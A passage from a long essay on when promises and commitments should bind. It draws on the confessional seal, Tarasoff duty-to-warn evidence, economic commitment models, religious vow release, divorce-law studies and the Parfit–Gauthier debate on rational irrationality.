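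Even so, Yudkowsky doubts that he can endorse rules with no exceptions. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, which was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but only thanked him and shook his hand. The sabotage sank the ferry and killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he cannot bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did.

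The sinking is very close to what his own rule forbids, so his hesitation matters. Haukelid had no money or power to gain from sinking the ferry, unlike a man who robs a bank for the greater good. His reasons were therefore less suspect than B's would be.

### Chances that exist because nobody expects you to take them

Even if B's judgement were perfect, he might have a reason not to act on it. Yudkowsky imagines a serial killer who confesses to a Catholic priest that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. The seal of the confessional forbids the priest to reveal what he has heard for any reason. Yudkowsky, who is not religious, thinks the priest should stay silent. Without the seal, the killer would not have come, and the priest would have had no chance to talk him out of killing again.

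For example, suppose that 100 people are each planning a murder. If priests always keep the seal, 40 of them confess, and the priests dissuade one in four, which prevents 10 murders. If priests report such plans to the police, only 12 people confess, and the police stop three in four of them, which prevents 9. If 14 people still confessed, reporting would prevent more murders than the seal, so the argument for the seal depends on how many people would stop confessing without it.

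Once a killer is in the confessional, though, reporting him has a 75% chance of preventing the murder, while persuading him has only a 25% chance. A priest who thinks only about the man in front of him will always want to report. If penitents know that priests think this way, most won't come to confession. This is a commitment problem like B's in the trust game, except that the priest would break his word to save lives rather than to make money.

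Yudkowsky chose a priest because a psychiatrist might break confidentiality "just this once", and the killer knows it. The Church would condemn a priest who broke the seal, whoever the penitent was, so penitents don't have to rely on the priest's character alone. In Fessler and Quintelier's terms, the Church adds an objective commitment to whatever subjective one he has.

But if the priest could tip off the police without anyone ever finding out, the next killer would still come to confess. Yudkowsky answers that being trusted is hard to separate from being trustworthy, since others can often guess what sort of person they are dealing with. That may be true of a friend, but it is less convincing for a penitent who meets a priest through a screen and judges him by the reputation of the clergy. Penitents could learn that priests in general make secret exceptions, but if only one priest did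 so, he might go unnoticed for life.

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte is supposed to have said that he would not break his word even to save humanity. The theologian Abraham Heschel took this to mean that Fichte cared more about his own righteousness than about everyone else's fate. Yudkowsky defends Fichte, arguing that if people can guess that you would lie when the world is at stake, they will stop believing you exactly when you most need them to. He adds that higher stakes do not change this reasoning. The confessional example supports this, because if each plot threatened a whole city, the comparison would be between 10 cities and 9.

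However, Fichte's refusal covers far more cases than this argument justifies. Suppose he has promised to meet a friend at noon, and on the way he gets a chance to save humanity that would make him late. His friend's trust did not create this chance, and he would still have it if everyone knew he would take it. The priest's chance, by contrast, would mostly disappear if killers expected him to take it. The argument therefore supports keeping your word in cases like the priest's, but not in cases like Fichte's meeting.

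### What happened when therapists had to warn

American law provides a rough test of the confessional argument. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him briefly detained, but a superior had him released, and nobody warned her or her family. Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

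Many other states later adopted similar rules, at different times and in different forms. Some require a therapist to warn the potential victim or the police, while others only permit it. If the confessional argument is right, required warnings will keep some dangerous patients away from therapy or stop them from talking, which could cause more deaths than the warnings prevent.

*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states before and after these laws, and estimated that the laws requiring a warning raised the rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. If this is right, those laws did the opposite of what their supporters intended.

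An earlier version in Edwards's doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), gives more detail. It uses data from 1981 to 2003 and allows for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. Its two main estimates are that homicides increased by about 6% and 4.5%, and they differ only in whether a law counts from the year it passed or the year after. For killings by someone other than a stranger, the estimates are about 13% and 10%. That fits the theory, because the duty to warn applies only when the therapist can identify the victim. The laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery, which suggests that the estimates don't just reflect a general rise in crime.

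Surveys of therapists suggest how the laws might have had this effect. In a 1978 survey that Edwards cites, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In one from 1993, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

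The homicide estimates are uncertain. The standard errors in the dissertation imply that the true effect could be between roughly zero and 12% on one estimate, and between about 1% and 9% on the other. States did not adopt the laws at random, and homicide rose and fell sharply in these years for other reasons, including crack cocaine, which Edwards could measure only crudely. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that comparisons like this one can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time.

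The effect is also suspiciously large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have had to rise by about 50% to raise all homicides by 5%. Edwards replies that the laws could also affect people they deter from seeking treatment, so the relevant group is larger. Even so, a legal duty that seldom applies would have had to change the behaviour of many patients.

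Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't show that an absolute seal is best. States without a duty to warn didn't bind therapists to silence as the Church binds priests. Laws that let therapists decide whether to warn had no clear effect on homicide, but the estimate of their effect is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 10% fall to an 11% rise. Some of the harm may also have come from therapists turning away dangerous patients for fear of being sued, and priests have no such reason to turn away penitents.

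The evidence therefore counts more against requiring a breach than against permitting one. Legislators in some states have since left therapists some room for judgement. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* reports that 37 states had statutes on the subject, some permitting a warning and others requiring one. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a law that took effect in 2013 clarified that California's therapists must protect potential victims but need not warn them. A therapist who warns the victim and the police is immune from liability, and one who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can protect the victim in another way.

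### Floors, penalties and checks

A person who expects only temptation should fix all his choices in advance, and one who expects only new information should fix none. The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines how much freedom a person should leave himself when he expects both and nobody else can verify what he learns.

In their model, a person divides his money between spending now and saving for later. Suppose he has 100 for this year and next. His need for money this year, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and only he will learn its value. He should spend 100θ/(1 + θ) this year, using a standard (logarithmic) measure of the benefit of spending. But when the time comes, he will give next year only 0.8 of the weight he now thinks it deserves, so he will want to spend 100θ/(θ + 0.8). If θ is 1, he should spend 50 but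 will want to spend 55.6.

Even the greatest possible need, θ = 1.5, would justify spending only 60. He will want to spend more than that whenever θ is above 1.2, so he loses nothing by ruling out such amounts in advance. The best limit is lower, at 55.6, which means he must save at least 44.4 and can otherwise do as he likes. This limit restricts him whenever θ is above 1. His average need in those cases is 1.25, for which 55.6 is the right amount.

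Under this rule, he knowingly gives up some justified spending. When his need really is 1.5, he ought to spend 60 but can't. If he gave next year only half the weight it deserves, he would do best to commit to spending exactly 50 whatever his need. Amador and colleagues show more generally that the required minimum saving rises as temptation gets stronger. A simple minimum is the best possible rule only for certain patterns of need, but most patterns qualify when temptation is weak.

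Their result also assumes that needs have an upper limit. In a footnote, they consider a Pareto distribution, which has no limit, so very great needs are rare but possible. If next year gets 0.8 of its proper weight, the best rule depends on how rare the great needs are. He should keep complete freedom if more than about 3% of needs are over twice the smallest possible one, and have none if fewer are. So knowing that an extreme emergency is possible is not enough to decide whether to allow for it.

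*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two results of the original paper, which had concluded that with only two possible levels of need, the best arrangement never wastes money, and that people with the greatest needs never face a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov show that the best arrangement sometimes makes a person throw money away if he claims a great need. Their earlier working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), describes such an arrangement as a penalty for withdrawing savings. The person can still withdraw his money, but the penalty makes it unattractive to fake an emergency.

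A person who makes a commitment may not need a penalty for breaking it if somebody else can check whether an emergency is real. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, by Halac and Yared, studies a person who has better information than his superior but always wants to go further than he should. When the cost of checking is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. He can choose anything below the limit, and if he needs to exceed it, he can ask for a check and then do whatever the facts justify. B's exception for a closed bridge works this way.

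When a penalty is the only protection against breaking a promise, the way it varies with the size of the shortfall affects which promises people keep. Carrillo and Dewatripont (2001), in *Promises, Promises…*, model a person who promises to put a certain amount of effort into a task and loses money or reputation if he falls short. Suppose he wants his future self to put in 100 units of effort but knows that without a promise he will put in only 50.

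If the penalty for falling short of a promise starts near zero and grows at an increasing rate, small failures carry almost no penalty. In one of Carrillo and Dewatripont's examples, a person facing this kind of penalty does best to promise 80, knowing that he will deliver only 60. He breaks his promise but still does more than he would have without it. If the penalty instead rises by the same amount for every unit of shortfall, even the first unit carries a substantial penalty, and with the same preferences he promises 100 and delivers 100.

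A fixed amount of guilt for any breach can discourage trivial breaches without ruling out important ones. B's guilt is 25 whenever he breaks his word, which is enough to stop him from doing so to gain 5 by avoiding an errand, but not to save a life. If his guilt began near zero and grew with the harm he did, he would cheat on small things all the time. But because fixed guilt is the same whatever his reason, he would also break his word for a bribe worth more than 25.

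### Is it rule worship?

Suppose now that B knows that breaking his promise would be better and that nobody's trust depends on what he does, but he keeps it anyway. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this rule worship. He argued that if the reason for having a rule is that following it usually does good, that reason disappears when you know that following it will do harm.

B's error rate weakens this objection, because in the original example he was convinced 58.5 times that a breach was justified and was right only 9 times. But some cases leave little room for error. Suppose that 6 of the 10 justified breaches are as obvious as a child bleeding in the street, and that B mistakes only one of the 990 ordinary cases for such an emergency. If he made exceptions only for obvious emergencies, he would break 6 promises rightly and 1 wrongly, or 0.7% of the total. Neither his fallibility nor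 A's trust gives him a good reason to refuse those exceptions.

Another defence of strict rules is based on what happens when many people judge for themselves. *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. Someone who thinks an assassination would do good is probably wrong. Even if he is right, far more people believe they can predict the effects of an assassination than can, and every leader has some armed opponent who thinks him a disaster. The rule protects a country only if everyone follows it, including the few whose predictions are correct.

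The post then proposes general tests for which rules deserve this treatment, with limited success. Asking what would happen if everybody did the same would require Ukraine to disband its army, because a world without armies would be better. A ban on being the first to break a working rule would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger spread falsehoods for a good cause, since plenty of people already do. The post finally suggests avoiding anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless keeping the rule would leave you at the mercy of an opponent who breaks it. The post notes that this doesn't settle how much you must be losing before you may break the rule too.

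R. M. Hare gave the best-known reply to the charge of rule worship in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature, and they feel a strong reluctance to break them. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best for people to have. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias towards himself, who could judge every case on its merits. Human beings are short of time and information and good at finding excuses to exempt themselves, so when they think critically they have reason to choose firm principles and then mostly stick to them.

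On this view, B has a reason for keeping his word that he can defend in a calm moment, so he isn't worshipping a rule, even when he keeps a promise he should have broken. But Hare thought people should be able to override everyday principles. They have to think critically when two principles conflict, and sometimes when a case is very unusual. His theory supports a strong reluctance to break promises more clearly than it supports being unable to consider breaking them.

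Bernard Williams objected that people can't keep the two levels apart. Someone who values loyalty to his friends for its own sake doesn't see it as a way to produce good results, and he might hold to it less firmly if he did. If B believes that honesty is worth having because it usually turns out well, he can always ask whether it will turn out well this time, and once he asks, he has started to consider breaking his word. This is a real danger, but understanding why we have a disposition doesn't always weaken it. Parents can learn that evolution made them love their children because loved children were more likely to survive, and still find it unthinkable to abandon them.

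## What harm can an unbreakable commitment do, and who should be able to release it?

A parent who finds it unthinkable to abandon a child will seldom have reason to regret that commitment. But people also make vows carelessly or in anger, and circumstances change afterward. Others can exploit someone they know will never leave. A person can avoid much of this harm without having to decide, while tempted, whether to release himself from the commitment, but then someone else usually has to decide, and may decide badly.

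### Vows that nobody should keep

Posen Library's *Jephthah's Daughter in Early Jewish Literature* summarises the biblical story of Jephthah, an Israelite commander. Before a battle, he vows that if God gives him victory, he will sacrifice whatever comes out of his door to meet him when he returns. His only child, a daughter, comes out first. He tells her that he cannot take back his vow, and he carries it out.

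Someone who won't consider breaking a vow has little reason to check whether he has understood it correctly. The rabbis judged Jephthah harshly. In *Jephthah's Daughter*, Kadari describes a midrash (a rabbinic interpretation of scripture) in which his daughter argues that the Torah commands offerings of cattle, not of people, and that Jacob once vowed a tithe of everything God gave him but did not sacrifice any of his twelve sons. Jephthah is not persuaded. According to the rabbis, the vow did not even require the sacrifice, because something unfit for the altar cannot become a holy offering.

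In New Advent's *Question 88. Vows*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas quotes a saying that Jephthah was foolish to make his vow and wicked to keep it. Offering God an animal wasn't wrong, but Jephthah had worded his vow so loosely that a donkey or a person could meet its terms. Aquinas thinks nobody should keep a vow that has an evil result.

Careful wording would have saved Jephthah's daughter, but it can't protect people from changes they can't foresee. *Shvuot Chapter 6*, part of Maimonides' twelfth-century code of Jewish law, discusses a man who swears never to benefit from a certain person, who then becomes the city scribe. The oath may have done little harm at first, but he now has to do without the scribe's services. A man who vows to fast every week and later develops diabetes is in more serious trouble. If he finds it unthinkable to break the vow, he may not even ask his doctor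 whether he should.

### A partner who cannot leave

Suppose that A and B run a business that earns 100 a year, and that B could earn 40 elsewhere. A decides how to divide the money, and B can only accept his share or leave. The least that A has to pay him depends on what would stop him from leaving:

| B's attitude to leaving | The least A has to pay him |
|---|---|
| He would leave for any better offer | 40 |
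| He would feel guilt worth 25 | 15 |
| He finds it unthinkable | 0 |

In the trust game, B gained from being bound, because A would otherwise have kept the money. Here, being bound lets A take everything. Guilt also costs B money, but it leaves him some protection, because he will still leave if A takes too much.

A can exploit B in this way only if A knows that B won't leave. If A thought B might leave, A would keep paying him. B's commitment is useful in the trust game because A knows about it, but that knowledge also makes B easier to exploit. A decent partner would share the money fairly anyway, so B should be particularly careful about whom he commits to.

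Divorce law provides some evidence of what happens when leaving becomes easier, although it changes a legal barrier, not a mental one. Before about 1970, a wife in most American states could get a divorce only if her husband consented or she proved in court that he was at fault, for example through cruelty or adultery. She could move out without a divorce, but she could not remarry or take a share of the couple's assets. Most states then introduced unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end the marriage alone.

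*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared the 36 states and the District of Columbia that made this change with 14 states that had made it earlier or never made it. Like Edwards's study of the duty to warn, it relies on states having changed their laws in different years. Stevenson and Wolfers expected the reform to help even wives who stayed, since a wife who can credibly threaten to leave can demand better treatment.

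Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that the reform lowered the suicide rate among women by an average of 8.3% over the following twenty years, which is about 4 or 5 fewer deaths a year for every million women. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 13%. The fall was largest in the long run and came mainly from women aged 25 to 65, who were the most likely to be married. They found no clear effect on suicide among men.

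Stevenson and Wolfers measured violence using surveys of couples from 1976 and 1985. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in states with the reform and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference, about 4.3 points after rounding, is roughly a third of the average rate of 11.7%. Violence by wives also fell. Divorce rates had risen too little to explain the drop, so they conclude that the threat of leaving must have changed how some couples behaved.

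These surveys are weaker evidence than the suicide figures because 31 states had changed their laws before the first survey. Killings of women by their partners also fell by about 10%, but the fall may have begun before the reforms. When Stevenson and Wolfers allowed for a separate suicide trend in each state, the estimated effect on women's suicides shrank only slightly but became too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

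California also complicates the evidence because it adopted unilateral divorce, legal abortion and several other reforms together in 1969, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *The California Effect*, Hoehn-Velasco, Penglase and colleagues (2024) re-examined four studies of such reforms, including the one on female suicide, and report that the results weaken without California and in most cases stop being statistically significant. However, Stevenson and Wolfers had reported that leaving out any single state made little difference.

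Results from other countries also conflict. *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* compares married and unmarried couples in Spain before and after a similar reform, and estimates that conflict between spouses fell by 27 to 36%. In Mexico, Garcia-Ramos (2021), in *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence*, finds no change in men's violence against their partners at first, but a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the long term. Calabresi (2024), in *Don't Leave Me Alone*, also finds a rise in physical violence there, but only between five and nine years after the reform. *Do Spouses Negotiate in the Shadow of the Law?* (2019) finds no effect on suicide or homicide in Mexico. A right to leave may give a wife little power when she has nowhere to go and no income of her own, and some husbands may become more violent when they fear losing control.

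A new divorce law changes very little for a wife who finds leaving unthinkable. She can't honestly threaten to use it, so it will protect her only if her husband wrongly believes she might.

### Threats that hurt both sides

Aquinas distinguishes a promise, which is to do something for someone, from a threat, which is to do something against someone. Schelling observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat burdens him only when it fails. If a threat fails, a man who can't consider backing down has to carry it out, although by then doing so may only hurt both sides.

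In a feud, this can happen repeatedly. Suppose that members of two clans would kill 10 people in a generation if nobody took revenge. Each clan swears to avenge all its dead, including those killed in revenge. The oaths deter all but 2 of the original killings, but each killing can now lead to another. If that happens half the time, each of the 2 results in an average of 2 deaths, including the first, and the oaths reduce the total from 10 to 4. If it happens nine times in ten, each results in an average of 10 deaths, and the total rises to 20.

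A firmer oath may also deter more of the original killings. But if nine in ten killings lead to another, the oaths save lives only if they prevent more than nine in ten of the original killings. Frank's argument that visible anger deters cheats is therefore more convincing when the victim's anger ends the matter than when it starts a feud. Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem on a far larger scale, and sacred values can do similar damage when they block a peace deal that both sides need.

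### Promising less, or for less time

The simplest precaution is to promise less. Jephthah could have vowed to sacrifice a sheep. B decides what to exclude before anything tempts him to break the promise, but he can exclude only the problems he foresees. Narrow wording also helps people who want to evade a promise. A man who has promised not to sell his land to a developer may sell it to the developer's brother, so A has to read B's promises as carefully as a contract.

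A time limit also protects B against problems he has not thought of. Catholic religious orders require several years of temporary vows before permanent ones. In the business example, if B had promised to stay for five years, A could underpay him for those five years, but would then have to offer him at least 40 to keep him. Nobody has to judge whether B's reasons for leaving are good, because his promise ends on a fixed date. However, people can exploit a known end date. A seller who has promised to hold a price until June may delay the paperwork until July, and a partner who is about to leave has less reason to be honest in his last month.

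B could also be allowed to release himself, but only after a delay. About a third of the states with unilateral divorce require the couple to live apart first, for between six months and five years. If the man who takes 60 today over 100 tomorrow had to give ten days' notice, he would wait for the 100. Someone whose reason for release lasted longer than ten days could still get out. But a notice period doesn't help someone who has to act at once, and it can keep a wife legally tied to a violent husband for longer.

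### Release by the person who holds the promise

A can also release B from a promise B made to him. Suppose that breaking the promise would gain B 50 and cost A 20. If B pays A 35 for his release, each ends up 15 better off. B hasn't broken his word, because A has released him, so even someone who finds it unthinkable to break a promise can ask for a release. B's bias also matters less, because A has no reason to believe his excuses.

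But A can abuse the power to release B from the promise by demanding 49 in return, or by refusing out of spite. B can also bully A into agreeing. A may also give too little weight to other people. If B wants to break the promise in order to help a stranger who can't pay for B's release, A could refuse.

Letting only the person to whom a commitment was made release it gives the least protection against exploitation, since that person benefits from keeping the other bound. Under the old divorce laws, a wife who could not prove that her husband was at fault needed his consent to divorce. Threats have the opposite problem. The person under threat would always agree to cancel it, so a threat that he could cancel would deter nobody.

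### Release by somebody else

Jephthah had made his vow to God, so he could not simply ask for a release. Aquinas compares a vow to a law a person makes for himself. Like any law, it may be good in most cases but in a particular case be harmful, useless or an obstacle to something better. Someone then has to decide whether the vow still applies, and Aquinas gives that decision to a superior in the Church. The superior can cancel the vow (a dispensation) or replace it with another obligation (a commutation).

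Aquinas leaves the decision to release a vow to a superior in the Church rather than to the vower, because in his view only a superior can speak for God. On vows of fasting, he adds that people easily misjudge matters that concern themselves. He makes an exception when the vow is clearly unlawful and the vower cannot reach a superior. If a superior cancels a vow for no apparent reason, the vower still sins by breaking it, but if there is real doubt, the vower may rely on the superior's decision.

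Under the Jewish law that Maimonides describes, one sage or three ordinary people can release a person from an oath, but nobody can release himself. The swearer must normally appear in person and say that he regrets the oath. This resembles slack that takes effort to use, because he has to explain himself to others each time. Those hearing him can point out consequences that he overlooked. If he has sworn to divorce his wife, for instance, they may warn him that people will gossip about the couple's children. If he still doesn't regret the oath, he has to keep it.

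The requirement can be strict. The man whose enemy became the city scribe cannot be released just by saying that he would never have sworn if he had known about the appointment, because he may only be sorry that his enemy got the job. He has to regret the oath itself.

Sages can also use this procedure to release people from vows of revenge. Sebrow's *What Makes a Valid Pesach?* explains that a sage looks for an "opening", a fact the person did not have in mind when making the vow. The sage may ask whether the person realised that the vow broke the biblical ban on taking revenge and bearing grudges. This gives a man in a feud a respectable way to back down, which the clans in the example badly needed.

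If the grounds for release are too broad, oaths mean very little. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *Nedarim 9:1* presents an early rabbinic debate about this. Rabbi Eliezer would release a man who says he would not have sworn if he had thought of his parents' dignity. The other sages refuse, unless the oath concerned his parents. Rabbi Zadok remarks that one might as well appeal to the glory of God. Almost anyone could claim to have overlooked that, so there would be no oaths left.

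The timing of a release also matters. Maimonides allows a sage to release a man who has already broken his oath, even when officials have tied him up to be whipped for it. If B could count on this, he could break his word first and look for a sage afterwards, much as if he had made a conditional pledge. A release in advance raises the opposite problem, because a person could vow with the escape clause already in mind. According to The Jewish Press (2016), a person can declare at the Jewish New Year that his vows in the coming year will be void, but this works only if he has forgotten the declaration when he makes the vow. Peninei Halakha, a modern guide to Jewish law, adds that the yearly annulment of past vows covers vows a person has forgotten, but not a specific vow he remembers.

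A swearer might try to rule out release by taking a second oath never to seek it. Maimonides says he can ask for release from the second oath and then from the first. Release is harder to get when the first oath involves somebody else. If Reuven made Shimon swear, a sage may release Shimon only in Reuven's presence, so Reuven at least learns that he can no longer rely on the oath.

A third party with the power to release someone from a commitment may have his own interests. The passage from Numbers in Sefaria's *Matot ~ Vows, oaths and more* allows a husband to annul his wife's vows, but only on the day he learns of them. The Jewish Press notes that the power covers only certain vows, such as those that would cause her hardship or damage the marriage, but he is hardly a neutral judge of what damages his marriage. In the thirteenth century, the papacy let many people who had vowed to go on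 crusade pay money instead, and critics such as the chronicler Matthew Paris complained that the Church was profiting from their vows.

A good judge also can't help if nobody consults him. In another midrash that Kadari describes, the high priest Phinehas could have annulled Jephthah's vow, but thought it beneath him to visit such an ignorant man. Jephthah, as leader of Israel, was too proud to go to Phinehas, and his daughter died.

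### Instructions for a future illness

Some people fear being able to escape a commitment more than they fear being trapped in it. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder knows that during manic episodes he feels better than ever, refuses his medication and spends his savings. While he is well, he can write a psychiatric advance directive, which records what treatment he would accept or refuse if he became too ill to decide. In some directives, often called Ulysses contracts, the patient tells doctors to treat him even if he objects at the time.

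Such a directive does not make refusing treatment unthinkable. The man does refuse, but he has asked others to overrule him. He chooses the treatment when he is well, and doctors later judge whether he has become too ill to decide. Laws differ on whether he can revoke the directive at that point. Washington State lets him decide this when he signs it, and the Netherlands introduced special rules for binding directives in 2008.

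In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who commented on such directives supported them, most often because they expected illness to distort their thinking. People who chose to comment may not be typical, though. Patients may need help to write any kind of directive. In an American trial that Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published in 2006, 61% of patients offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others.

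Doctors could abuse a binding directive by treating any disagreement as a symptom, and relatives could use it to get a difficult person into hospital. Staff could also press a patient to sign. The patient may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as the side effects of a drug, without updating the document. An independent second doctor and an expiry date would help. The patient could also list the signs that should bring the directive into force, such as four nights without sleep. Others can check these signs, just as they can check whether the bridge is closed in B's exception. Hard cases would remain, because poor sleep and unusual cheerfulness can have causes other than illness, such as falling in love.

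### Can a person make a promise to himself?

If the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, a promise to oneself seems to bind nobody. Someone who promises himself that he will give up smoking can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer used a similar argument to deny that people have any duties to themselves.

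One can accept this and say that B has only made a resolution. Breaking it may be weak or foolish, but it wrongs nobody. The resolution could still be useful. If Ainslie is right, B has a reason to refuse today's cigarette whether or not he owes anyone anything, because smoking it would make him expect to smoke tomorrow.

Other philosophers find the puzzle unconvincing. Daniel Muñoz argued in 2020 that a person can coherently have a duty from which he can release himself. If B makes a promise to A, he is bound until A releases him, even though A could do so at any time. In the same way, if B promises himself not to smoke and then smokes without first releasing himself, he has broken his promise. This answers the logical objection, but B can still release himself just before he lights the cigarette.

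B's release might not count if he gives it during a craving, just as A's would not count if B had frightened her into giving it. B would then have to wait until he was calm to release himself. This condition seems reasonable and would make self-promises more useful. But B also has to judge whether he is calm, and he may wrongly feel sure that he is when he badly wants a cigarette.

Another reply, from Paul Schofield, is that a person can have duties to himself because he has different points of view at different times in his life. B might owe it to himself at seventy not to ruin his lungs, and B at thirty has no right to waive that duty for the older man. This is plausible for smoking, but B would owe the older man healthy lungs even if he had never promised anything. If he instead owes the promise to the younger self who made it, nobody is left to release him. A man who promised himself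 at twenty to become a great poet would still be bound at fifty, even if his poems were bad.

In practice, B can avoid the puzzle by making the promise to someone else. A religious person can make a vow to God, and under the rules Maimonides describes, he can't release himself even from an oath sworn in private. Someone who isn't religious could promise his daughter that he will stop smoking. She might let him off too easily if she felt sorry for him, so he could have her agree to wait until at least the next day before granting any request for release.

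## Is it rational to honour a commitment that has become the worse choice?

Keeping a promise can become the worse choice for the person who made it, even without an emergency or a change of heart. This happens to B in the trust game once A has handed over the money. B benefits from finding it unthinkable to break his word if that earns him A's trust. It doesn't follow that keeping his word is rational once he has the money, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it is.

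### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case based on Schelling's work. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. Opening it is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous, because he may shoot one child to show he is serious.

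The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to please kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that he is in agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down the car's registration number, so the robber's best course is to flee.

Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". In the same way, B could have excellent reasons to become someone who can't break his word, and still act irrationally whenever keeping it leaves him worse off.

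David Gauthier, who calculated when a disposition to cooperate benefits people, disagrees. He holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. The robber example makes this hard to believe, but the claim seems more reasonable when applied to promises.

### When only the cost remains

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. B's crops will be ready next week and A's a week later. Suppose a farmer gains 20 from being helped with his harvest and loses 8 by helping with the other's. If they help each other, each has a net gain of 12. If A helps and B doesn't help in return, B gains 20 and A loses 8. B is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about A. He is also a poor liar, and A is a good judge of sincerity.

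Once B's crops are in, he already has the 20, and helping A would only reduce it to 12. B can foresee before the harvest that he will have no reason to help, so he can't sincerely assure A that he will. A therefore leaves him to harvest alone.

Gauthier thinks that anyone who reasons like this has misunderstood his own reasons. If B's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, acting on that aim shouldn't leave him with 0 when he could have had 12. B should therefore compare whole courses of action instead of single acts. Giving A a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be worth 20. B could do both, but he can't choose them together, because someone who has chosen to cheat isn't sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. On Gauthier's view, this gives B a reason to help A even when helping can only leave him worse off.

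Parfit would agree that B should make himself trustworthy if he can, and that B will then help A. He would deny only that helping A is rational. This disagreement could affect what B does. Suppose that B finds, the morning after A has helped him, that he could stop being honest for a fortnight. On Parfit's understanding of self-interest, he should do so.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests Gauthier's view on a threat. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to blow them both up, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both over a coconut. Whether ignoring him is rational depends on how Gauthier states his principle:

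| Acting on a disposition is rational if the person... | Should B help A after his own harvest? | Should the islander ignore the threat and die? |
|---|---|---|
| had good reason to expect that acquiring it would benefit him | Yes | Yes |
| still has reason to think that acquiring it made his life better | Yes | Yes, if it once saved his life |
| has reason to think that having it benefits him now | No | No |

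Gauthier at first thought that acting on a disposition was rational if the person had good reason to acquire it, and he accepted that the islander should ignore the threat. He later required that the person still have reason to think that acquiring it had made his life better. Parfit replies that a disposition could pass this test because it saved the islander's life last year, but that this is no reason to die for a coconut today. Requiring the disposition to be useful now would avoid that result. But B's honesty, which was useful while he was negotiating with A, stops being useful once A has helped him, so this requirement would no longer support his acting on it.

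The case of the man with the drug raises a similar problem for Gauthier's view. Gauthier says that the man's crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, which leaves the behaviour with no further use. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and Gauthier's view still implies that he is acting rationally.

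The strength of a disposition may excuse a person from some kinds of criticism, but it can't make his act rational. A defender of Gauthier might object that if B finds cheating unthinkable, he can't cheat, so cheating can't be what he ought to do. Parfit replies that, in the sense that matters, a person could have acted otherwise if only his own desires and dispositions stopped him. An islander who couldn't bring himself to hand over the coconut would still be making a terrible mistake.

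B's belief that keeping his word was rational wouldn't show that it was, either. The belief might help him to become trustworthy, but useful beliefs can be false. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that acts are rational only when done by someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie.

Parfit's arguments seem decisive against the general claim that acts from a useful disposition are rational. But they don't show that B would be irrational to help A, because B may have reasons other than self-interest. He gave his word, and A worked in his fields because of it. Parfit accepts that it may be rational to keep a promise against one's own interests, and denies only that we can prove this by appealing to self-interest. If the promise itself gives B a strong enough reason, helping A isn't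 the worse choice, even though it is against B's interests.

### A million dollars for an intention

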